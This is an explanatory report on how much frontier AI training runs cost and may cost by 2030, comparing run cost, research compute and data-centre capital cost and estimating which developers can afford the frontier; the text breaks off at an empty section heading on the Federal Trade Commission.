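# How many developers will be able to afford frontier AI training by 2030?

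## What does it mean to afford a frontier training run?

Frontier AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Each is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers find good values for the parameters by training the model. Computers repeatedly feed it text, code and images, measure how badly it predicts the next piece, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the computers adjust the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The whole computation that produces one model is called a training run, and at the frontier it uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for months.

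A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models that match or nearly match the best of their time. Few organisations do this, in large part because it is expensive. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and warned that soon only the richest organisations would be able to afford them. Forecasters disagree about how many developers will still be able to pay in 2030. Some of the disagreement is about technology and markets, but much of it comes from using "cost" for three different sums of money, which can differ more than tenfold for the same data centre.

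### Counting computation

Engineers usually measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. They count the total FLOP, however long the run takes, and use FLOP per second to rate chips.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model that uses a trillion parameters on each token and trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 FLOP, not counting reinforcement learning.

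### Who pays

The developer pays first, using revenue from its models. At the frontier, this revenue has rarely been enough, so three other parties help pay.

Cloud suppliers own most of the chips and rent them out, and several also own stakes in developers that rent from them. Anthropic gets most of its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three have also invested in Anthropic, buy its models and compete with it, according to the company's stock-market prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic is now moving towards its own data centres, but partners will find the land, power and buildings and run the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computing for five years at $125.2 billion in rent. Broadcom, a chip company, may provide up to $42 billion of financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion.

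Investors buy shares in the developer and accept the risk that it never makes a profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Lenders usually lend to whoever builds the data centre rather than to the developer, and the developer's promise to pay rent for years makes the loan look safe.

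These ties also complicate the count, because a developer that could not buy even one large data centre may still train at the frontier using capital, chips or cloud capacity from larger firms. Some forecasts count individual developers, while others count alliances, each made up of a developer and the larger firms that supply it.

### Run cost, research compute and capital cost

Run cost is the share of hardware wear, energy and rent attributed to a single training run. When a headline gives the price of a model, it is usually the run cost.

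Research compute is a developer's total spending on computing for experiments, data generation and training, not for serving users. Developers and analysts usually state it per year.

Capital cost is the upfront cost of buying the chips and building the data centre. They last for years and serve many training runs, so the capital cost is far larger than the cost of any one run.

The cost of a training run has no single definition, so two estimates for the same run can differ by a factor of two without either being wrong. Cottier and colleagues estimated costs for up to 45 models using different methods. Their main method counted electricity and wear on the hardware. Using cloud rental prices instead gave results about twice as high on average, which overstates the cost for a developer that owns its chips. For four models, they also estimated the full cost of development, including experiments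 and salaries.

### Pricing a run by the chip-hour

Take a run of 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia's H100, for several years the standard chip for this work. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and 40% of peak is a reasonable assumption for a large run. Then:

- 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours
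- 69 million chip-hours × $2 to $3 per hour ≈ $140 million to $210 million

To finish in four months, the developer would need about 24,000 chips.

The cost estimate changes in proportion to each input. At 30% utilisation, the same run costs $185 million to $280 million. The rental price matters more at the moment, because the range of $2 to $3 was fair in 2025 but is now low. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* recorded a 40% rise in H100 rents in 2026, as demand for AI coding tools and open models grew rapidly. On price lists that IntuitionLabs checked on 10 October 2026, the cloud companies Lambda and Runpod charged $3.99 an hour for an H100, and Amazon charged $5.97 for prepaid blocks of capacity. At those rates, the run costs roughly $280 million to $410 million.

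List prices are a poor guide to what a large developer pays, however, because the price depends heavily on how long the customer commits. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic told investors that computing under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year contracts. Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*, puts short-term computing at $5 billion for that quarter and the total compute bill at $9.9 billion. To get the low price per chip-hour, a buyer must be able to credibly promise to pay for years. A start-up with only enough cash for one run would probably pay more for the same computation than an established rival.

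At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, $10 billion buys 3.3 to 5 billion chip-hours, or about 5 × 10^27 to 7 × 10^27 FLOP, some 50 to 70 times the compute of the run above. Finishing in four months would take between 1.1 and 1.7 million H100s. Nobody keeps that many chips idle for a customer who wants them for only a few months. Somebody has to build the capacity first, so the estimate has to start from the cost of building it.

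### Pricing a run from the data centre

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to a May 2026 estimate in *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and here it covers only the computing equipment's power capacity.

According to the documentation of the model behind the estimate, Epoch AI assumes a site in the United States that belongs to a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The up-front sum covers Nvidia servers of the generation after the H100, the network that joins them, the building and its cooling, electrical substations and fibre cables. The yearly sum covers electricity, maintenance, staff, water and taxes. Electricity is the largest yearly expense, at about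 $0.6 billion given a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and the assumed rate of use. Power is hard to obtain in such quantities, but it costs much less than the chips.

Suppose the owner writes off the $38 billion evenly over five years and uses the site for a four-month run:

- $38 billion ÷ 5 years + $0.9 billion = $8.5 billion per year
- $8.5 billion × 4/12 ≈ $2.8 billion for the run

Journalists could accurately report either that the developer trained its model on a $38 billion cluster or that the model cost $2.8 billion to train. A reader who compares the first figure for one company with the second for its competitor will conclude that one spends 13 times as much as the other.

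Epoch AI also arrives at $8.5 billion a year, though its method differs slightly and the agreement is partly luck. It spreads the cost of the building over a longer life than that of the servers, which lowers the yearly cost, and adds a return for the site's investors, which raises it.

The most uncertain number in the calculation is the lifespan of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years instead of five, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. The four-month run therefore costs between $2.3 billion and $4.3 billion. The capital cost is also uncertain, but less so. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which tracks individual sites, puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

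The $2.8 billion figure also depends on somebody paying for the machines during the other eight months of the year and the other four years. This assumption matters more for affordability than any of the others. A hyperscaler can rent the machines to other customers during that time, but a developer that has leased the whole site has to use them for its own experiments and users or pay for them to sit idle.

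### The rest of the programme

To reach the frontier, a developer has to pay for many smaller experiments before the final training run. Researchers use these experiments to choose the model's design, data and training methods. Most don't produce anything useful, and large runs occasionally fail too. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million to train, about 6% of the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. A competitor with only $400 million could have paid for that run, but not for the experiments needed to design it.

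Developers must also pay research staff. Cottier and colleagues examined the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Staff pay, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the cost, hardware 47% to 67%, and energy only 2% to 6%.

Finally, the developer has to serve the model to its users, because they bring in the revenue that pays for the next one. Every answer takes computing, so a popular model adds to the bill, and a chip that is answering questions is not training anything. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three developers, Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai:

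| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, together with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | (under staff) | 27% | 15% |

The Chinese figures come from documents that the two companies published when they listed their shares. The Anthropic column is less reliable because it is based on press reports of the company's own late-2025 projections, but the later prospectus shows the same broad pattern. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that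 most of this went to research and less than a third to serving customers.

OpenAI's accounts use different categories, which makes comparison harder. The company spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, TechSpot reported, but that figure includes both computing and salaries. Probably at least half was computing, since $10.59 billion of it went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud supplier at the time. OpenAI spent $7.5 billion more on "cost of revenue", largely the expense of running models for users. Sales and marketing accounted for $5.73 billion of the $34 billion in total costs listed in Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses*. Marketing isn't part of training, but a developer that depends on subscriptions can hardly do without it. In 2024, OpenAI's total costs were $12.48 billion, according to the audited accounts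 in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*.

The cost of training at the one-gigawatt site depends on what is counted. A single four-month run costs $2.8 billion, and keeping the site busy with research all year would cost a developer $8.5 billion. If research compute made up 42% of the developer's spending, as it did of Anthropic's in 2025, its total budget would be about $20 billion a year, which would have to come from customers or investors. Whoever builds the site needs $38 billion before the first chip is switched on. Many large companies and a fair number of governments could find $2.8 billion once, but far fewer could find $20 billion a year or persuade someone else to put up $38 billion in return for a promise to pay rent.

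## What will a frontier training run cost in 2030?

Most forecasters of training costs extend a past trend. If the best-documented trend continues, the most expensive run will cost about $1 billion at the start of 2027 and $14 billion at the start of 2030. Other well-known forecasts reach $100 billion or more because they assume faster growth or give the price of the whole cluster of linked chips on which a developer trains. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed enough about its training to allow a first check, and most of its runs were smaller than outsiders had assumed.

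### Growth of 2.4-fold a year

Developers rarely reveal what they paid for a run, so *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much value the chips lost while training each model. Its main results cover 41 models from October 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work for the same money. Judging by past improvement, the researchers assumed that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year, which is a fall of 0.14 orders of magnitude. Their formulas were:

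- value at the start of the run = purchase price × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)
- hardware cost of the run ≈ value at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10) is the yearly rate at which the value falls.

Suppose a chip costs $30,000, including its share of the server, and was released a year before a 100-day training run. It is worth $21,700 at the start and loses about $1,900 during the run, or 6% of its purchase price. The researchers then added 23% for the network between the servers, plus the cost of electricity. For OpenAI's GPT-4, the most expensive model in their data, this method gave a cost of $40 million, while the hardware cost about $800 million to buy.

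A line fitted through the 41 estimates rises 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud rental prices grow at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $40 million and came out in March 2023, so 3.8 years of growth would bring the cost to about $1 billion at the start of 2027, which is Cottier and colleagues' published forecast. Another three years would multiply that by 2.4^3, or 13.8, to about $14 billion at the start of 2030. The cost would reach $33 billion by the end of that year, so the estimate depends heavily on which date "by 2030" means.

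Small differences in the growth rate also compound over time. Starting again from GPT-4, the low end of the interval gives a cost of $4.5 billion at the start of 2030, and the high end gives $56 billion. This range covers only the uncertainty about past growth, not the chance that growth will slow down or speed up.

The result depends heavily on whether Google's models are included. Google trained them on its own chips, called TPUs, which it did not sell at the time, so the researchers had to estimate what the chips cost to produce. Without those models, the growth rate for the remaining 22 was higher, at 3.0. At that rate, the cost of a frontier training run would rise from GPT-4's $40 million to $70 billion at the start of 2030, five times the projection that includes Google's models.

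### The $140 billion line

*The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024), published in Fortune in April 2024, reported a much higher figure from Epoch AI. The middle line of Epoch AI's projection put the hardware cost of the most expensive models, excluding salaries, at $140 billion by 2030. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called the line "a naive extrapolation based on historical data" and not a forecast that takes everything into account.

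Most of the tenfold gap between $14 billion and $140 billion comes from the growth rate. Sevilla told Meyer that training compute was growing fourfold a year and efficiency was improving 1.3-fold, so costs were rising about 3.1-fold. At that rate, GPT-4's $40 million cost grows to $84 billion at the start of 2030 and $140 billion in June. Epoch AI may have started from a different figure, but annual growth of 3.1-fold instead of 2.4-fold is enough to raise the cost 5.5-fold by the start of 2030. The rest of the gap comes from comparing a mid-year estimate with one for the start of the year.

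The purchase price of a cluster differs from the projected $140 billion "hardware cost", and would be higher if past trends continued. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of buying the hardware for frontier runs grew 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would rise from $800 million for GPT-4 to about $400 billion by the start of 2030.

This growth can't continue indefinitely. Lennart Heim, who studied computing trends with Sevilla, warned in 2023 that the hardware cost of one frontier model could theoretically exceed the entire gross domestic product of the United States around the mid-2030s. He argued that a developer would slow down long before then unless the models became extremely useful. The historical data alone can't show when growth will slow, and they don't clearly favour 2.4 over 3.1 because the estimate depends heavily on the price of Google's chips.

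### Amodei's forecasts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made some of the boldest forecasts, though not always about the same kind of cost. In August 2023 he said models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. In 2024 he said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, and up to $10 billion within the following two years. Cottier and colleagues took this to mean run cost and noted that it was ahead of their trend.

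In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said that he expected clusters worth more than $10 billion in 2026 and that companies hoped to build $100 billion clusters by 2027.

The forecasts about models were too high, at least if they referred to the cost of a training run. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost an estimated $400 million to train, 4% of the $10 billion Amodei had thought possible for that year. The forecasts about clusters were much less ambitious than they sound. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, $10 billion pays for about a quarter of a gigawatt and $100 billion for 2.6 gigawatts. If a developer used a $100 billion cluster for four months and wrote it off over five years, the hardware for that run would cost less than $7 billion.

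### How large could a run be?

Money is only one constraint. In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether developers could physically keep increasing training compute fourfold a year until 2030. The researchers concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4. They considered four limits, with chips counted in H100-equivalents, each having the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100:

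| Limit | Supply available for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Current types of chips and networks | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

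Latency is the unavoidable delay in each step of training. The computers must pass data through the model and work out how to correct it before they can start on the next batch. More chips allow larger batches, but beyond a certain size each extra example improves the model less. So a run needs a minimum number of consecutive steps, however many chips the developer owns.

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s drawing about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

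Six gigawatts of data centres would cost about $230 billion at Epoch AI's 2026 price. The 2024 study also put the necessary investment at hundreds of billions of dollars, but it estimated only what is feasible and did not predict whether anyone would spend that much.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extrapolates from the growth in training compute, which has increased four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that trend continues, a frontier run in 2030 would use 10^29 FLOP, about 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. The cluster would cost around $200 billion, but the cost per model would be only "billions of dollars" if the cost of the hardware is spread over its useful life.

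If the owner writes off $200 billion of hardware evenly over five years and uses it for a four-month run, the run costs $13 billion, before electricity and buildings. That is almost the same as the $14 billion projected from the 2.4-fold trend. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both calculations extend much the same history of growth in training runs.

Epoch AI considered the growth of investment the largest uncertainty, but it was also unsure how much better training methods would matter. It argued that such methods mostly help developers use more compute, and that researchers may need more compute to discover them. But if compute turned out not to be the bottleneck, capabilities could improve faster than Epoch AI predicted, and a developer could stay at the frontier with far less than 10^29 FLOP.

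### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added on X that many of the models used considerably less and that outsiders usually overestimated the compute. McCandlish also clarified that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

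A run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million to $410 million, depending on the price of an H100-hour. The 2.4-fold cost trend gives about $700 million for the most expensive run in mid-2026. The gap in compute is wider than the gap in cost. If training compute had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4, the largest run in mid-2026 would have used about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, 20 times the 10^26 FLOP that most Claude models stayed under.

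This is evidence against the steepest cost forecasts, but Anthropic gave no figure for any individual model. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and those could be the largest runs, which are the ones the trends describe. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes, pointed out in reply to backslashN that the statement is consistent with higher figures for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, and guessed that Fable 5 might have needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The statement also covers only released models, while Anthropic had at least three unreleased ones by November, and it doesn't cover OpenAI, Google, xAI or the Chinese developers. A single run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP by one of those other developers would put the largest run back on the trend.

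Nesov's own corrections show how outside estimates go wrong. Outsiders can see a model's price and speed, and from these they guess how many parameters it uses on each token and how many tokens it was worth training on. Nesov had assumed that the Opus 4 models, the tier below Fable, used 650 billion parameters per token and trained on 120 tokens for each of those parameters. After the disclosure, Nesov's guesses fell to 450 billion and 60. With the rule of six operations per parameter per token, they give:

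- before: 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP
- after: 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

Moderate errors in two guesses made the estimate of total FLOP four times too high. The estimated hardware fell by only half, however, from about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing to 25,000. Nesov had first assumed that Anthropic trained with 8-bit numbers, but now thinks it used 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes half as fast. An estimate of dollar cost can therefore be off by less than the FLOP estimate behind it.

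The boundary between one run and the next is also unclear. Nesov thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI probably continue training existing models instead of starting again for every release, and that one Opus model may have learned partly from the output of a larger Mythos model. If so, a low cost estimate for the smaller model could leave out an expensive run it depends on. A newcomer without the larger model could not train the smaller one for the same price.

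### Why one run can stay cheap while the total bill soars

From July to September 2026, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure, a rate of about $40 billion a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Even at list prices, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 1% of the annualised total, compared with the 6% of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending that went to GPT-4.5.

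Serving customers explains only part of the difference, since most of Anthropic's compute goes to research. If research accounts for at least half of the current compute bill, it costs at least about $20 billion a year. Ten runs of 10^26 FLOP would cost $1.4 billion to $4.1 billion, so a year of research compute would cost 5 to 14 times as much as all ten. Cottier and colleagues had assumed, from evidence on earlier models, that the total compute used to develop a model is only 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run.

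The remaining research compute goes into finding out what to train and how. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating artificial training data and reinforcement learning. But Kaplan thinks a developer with no limit on its research might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run. A company can get a better model by running thousands of small experiments and applying what it learns to a training run of the same size as before, which raises its research spending but not the cost of the run.

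Spending more on the first stage of training has not always been the best way to improve a model. After that stage, GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, an OpenAI model that relied on reinforcement learning to reason through problems. But o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability and GPT-4.5 scored 137, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic did not test every model under the same conditions, but a 12-point gap is large. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did equally well after the first stage, were 10 points apart.

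Reinforcement learning also makes FLOP a worse guide to cost. The model generates its attempts one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. If a developer achieved only 10% of the chips' peak speed instead of the usual 40%, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $560 million to $840 million at $2 to $3 per chip-hour. That is close to the 2.4-fold trend, so runs that look small in FLOP may cost more than their FLOP counts suggest.

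Developers also have reason to avoid very long runs because a competitor that starts later can use better chips and methods, and may overtake a run still in progress. Epoch AI therefore expected runs to keep lasting months rather than years. A developer with more chips can make one run bigger, but it can also train several models in parallel or replace its models more often.

### A revised estimate

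Larger runs may still be coming. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov expects it to begin in January 2027 and guesses that it will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. On H100s at $2 to $3 an hour, that would cost $2.1 billion to $3.2 billion. Nvidia's next generation of chips offered about 1.7 times the performance for a similar price, which would lower the cost to between $1.2 billion and $1.9 billion. If Nesov is right, the forecast of a $1 billion run by 2027 will have been only slightly early.

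The cost in early 2030 depends on which runs one starts from and how fast they grow:

- If a developer can stay at the frontier with 10^26 FLOP, its runs will become cheaper. Chips have improved about 1.3-fold a year in performance per dollar, which would reduce the cost to between $60 million and $100 million.
- If developers start from the $140 million to $410 million that such a run costs in 2026, and their costs grow 2.4-fold a year, a run will cost $2 billion to $6 billion.
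- If they start from Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next model and costs grow at the same rate, a run will cost $17 billion to $26 billion.

The most reasonable range for the cost of the world's largest run is $2 billion to $26 billion. Some developers could spend only the lower figure for a fixed 10^26 FLOP, but only if methods keep improving fast enough to make up for rivals' larger runs. A cost of $140 billion looks unlikely. To reach it by early 2030 from $1 billion in early 2027, developers would have to increase spending on their largest runs 5.2-fold a year, more than twice as fast as they did from 2016 to 2023.

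## How many developers can pay for the frontier today?

Five developers each had more than half a million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which SpaceX now owns. All five can pay for frontier training today, and Microsoft and Amazon probably could too. Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of the hardware they train on, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, largely from companies that also own shares in them. SpaceX is one of the largest suppliers of Anthropic's rented chips.

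### The five largest developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing each developer uses for research, training and serving users, regardless of who owns the chips. Its ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | Latest spending | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | About $50 billion on compute planned for 2026 | Cloud companies |
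| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million) | No separate figure | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million) | $18.8 billion on compute, January–September 2026 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64 million) | No separate figure | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70 million) | $19.6 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, for all of SpaceX | SpaceX |

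The OpenAI estimate has the firmest basis because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this to H100-equivalents using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably had. OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16 billion for 2025 allows a rough check of the estimate. If its fleet averaged about 1 million H100-equivalents over the year, OpenAI paid around $1.80 per hour for each, which is a believable price for a very large customer.

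The estimates for Google and Meta are much vaguer because Epoch AI knows roughly how much compute the parent companies own, but not how much of it goes to their frontier labs. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google Cloud gets about half of Google's machine-learning compute, and DeepMind shares the rest with other internal work, such as content recommendation. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and in mid-2025 it used roughly half its AI compute to choose posts and ads for users. It has since moved towards frontier AI and started renting compute from Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave.

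In an internal memo, OpenAI put the capacity of its competitor Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 70% of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year. Amazon's Indiana campus alone gave Anthropic about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

The five estimates total 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the share was about half. In both cases, others had several million H100-equivalents, while a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 24,000 for four months. So a physical shortage of chips did not keep a sixth developer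 out, although most of those chips were already being used for other work.

The gap between the leaders and everyone else has probably widened in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute this year, three times as much as in 2025. Its third-quarter results are consistent with that. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*) and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Стаценко, 2026, *Выручка OpenAI в III квартале достигла $10 млрд*). Its costs were therefore almost $21 billion, and a quarter of the planned compute budget would be about 60% of that.

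Anthropic is catching up with OpenAI. Its compute expense rose 77% in one quarter, to $9.863 billion, according to calculations from its prospectus in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If it spends the same in the fourth quarter, its total for 2026 will be $28.7 billion, a little over half of OpenAI's plan. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Because newer chips do more with the same power, Epoch AI expected computing capacity to grow about fourfold again. That would give OpenAI roughly 7 million H100-equivalents, more than all five developers combined had a year earlier.

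Google and Meta publish their total investment, but not what their AI laboratories cost. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, calculates that the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX reached an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the six companies spend the equivalent of OpenAI's yearly compute budget every 18 days. Much of that money buys the data centres that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, so adding the developers' compute bills to the total would count some hardware twice.

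### Companies outside the top five

Microsoft and Amazon have the money to train at the frontier, and both develop their own models, but it is less clear how much of their computing they keep for this. Epoch AI left them out of its estimates but thought their internal efforts might be large, given the companies' size. Klein lists Microsoft among the hyperscalers that also invest in computing for an internal laboratory, and says Amazon and Oracle have chosen to focus on selling capacity. Microsoft is therefore more likely to be the sixth developer, and Amazon could become the seventh if it changed strategy.

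Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do combined. The two American companies had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the same ratio, the six Chinese firms would have earned about $2.7 billion in total, just over a quarter of what Anthropic alone spent on compute.

Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, can use money from their other businesses to fund AI training. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned capital expenditure of 160 billion yuan, about $23 billion, for 2026. These budgets have to cover cloud customers and consumer apps as well as training. Alibaba's averages less than $18 billion a year, which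 is less than Anthropic spent on compute in nine months.

It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers whose models anyone can download, can afford frontier training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for export to China, but the size of one cluster is weak evidence of how many chips a company has for experiments. Epoch AI judges that DeepSeek's models are not too far behind the best in quality, so capability and spending clearly don't rise at the same rate.

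Whether Mistral, the leading French developer, can afford the frontier depends on which cost is counted. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, about $2 billion. That would pay for at least four training runs of 10^26 FLOP, even at the highest list price for an H100, but it would cover less than three weeks of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026. Mistral can afford a run of the size that most Claude models needed, but not the research Anthropic does to decide what goes into such a run.

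### Who stands behind OpenAI and Anthropic

For several years, the two independent developers each had one main backer. Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon backed Anthropic, in which Google was a second investor. These alliances now overlap, so the largest cloud companies back developers that compete with each other and with the cloud companies themselves.

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in October 2025. Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts first. OpenAI used that freedom in February 2026, when Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in it and supply more computing.

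OpenAI has continued to add suppliers. It leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, which is owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). At $38 billion per gigawatt, filling the campus would cost $380 billion. OpenAI's total compute target grew from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

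Anthropic has published more about its contracts because it is selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports minimum payments of $121.3 billion for Google's cloud, $110.0 billion for Amazon's and $44.9 billion for Microsoft's. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver. The three contracts make up 31% of the $895.4 billion it has promised to spend, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

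Some of that capacity is not certain to arrive, because about $213.8 billion of the total is for commitments that either side may still be able to cancel, or that depend on conditions such as a supplier securing financing, a building or a permit. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of this amount after September 2027, so it affects a count of developers for 2030 but not today's count.

The cloud companies' shares in Anthropic carry no votes. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon may own at most 12% of the company and Google at most 14.99%. But Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Amazon therefore has more to lose as an investor than as a cloud provider if Anthropic falls behind.

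### What the Federal Trade Commission found

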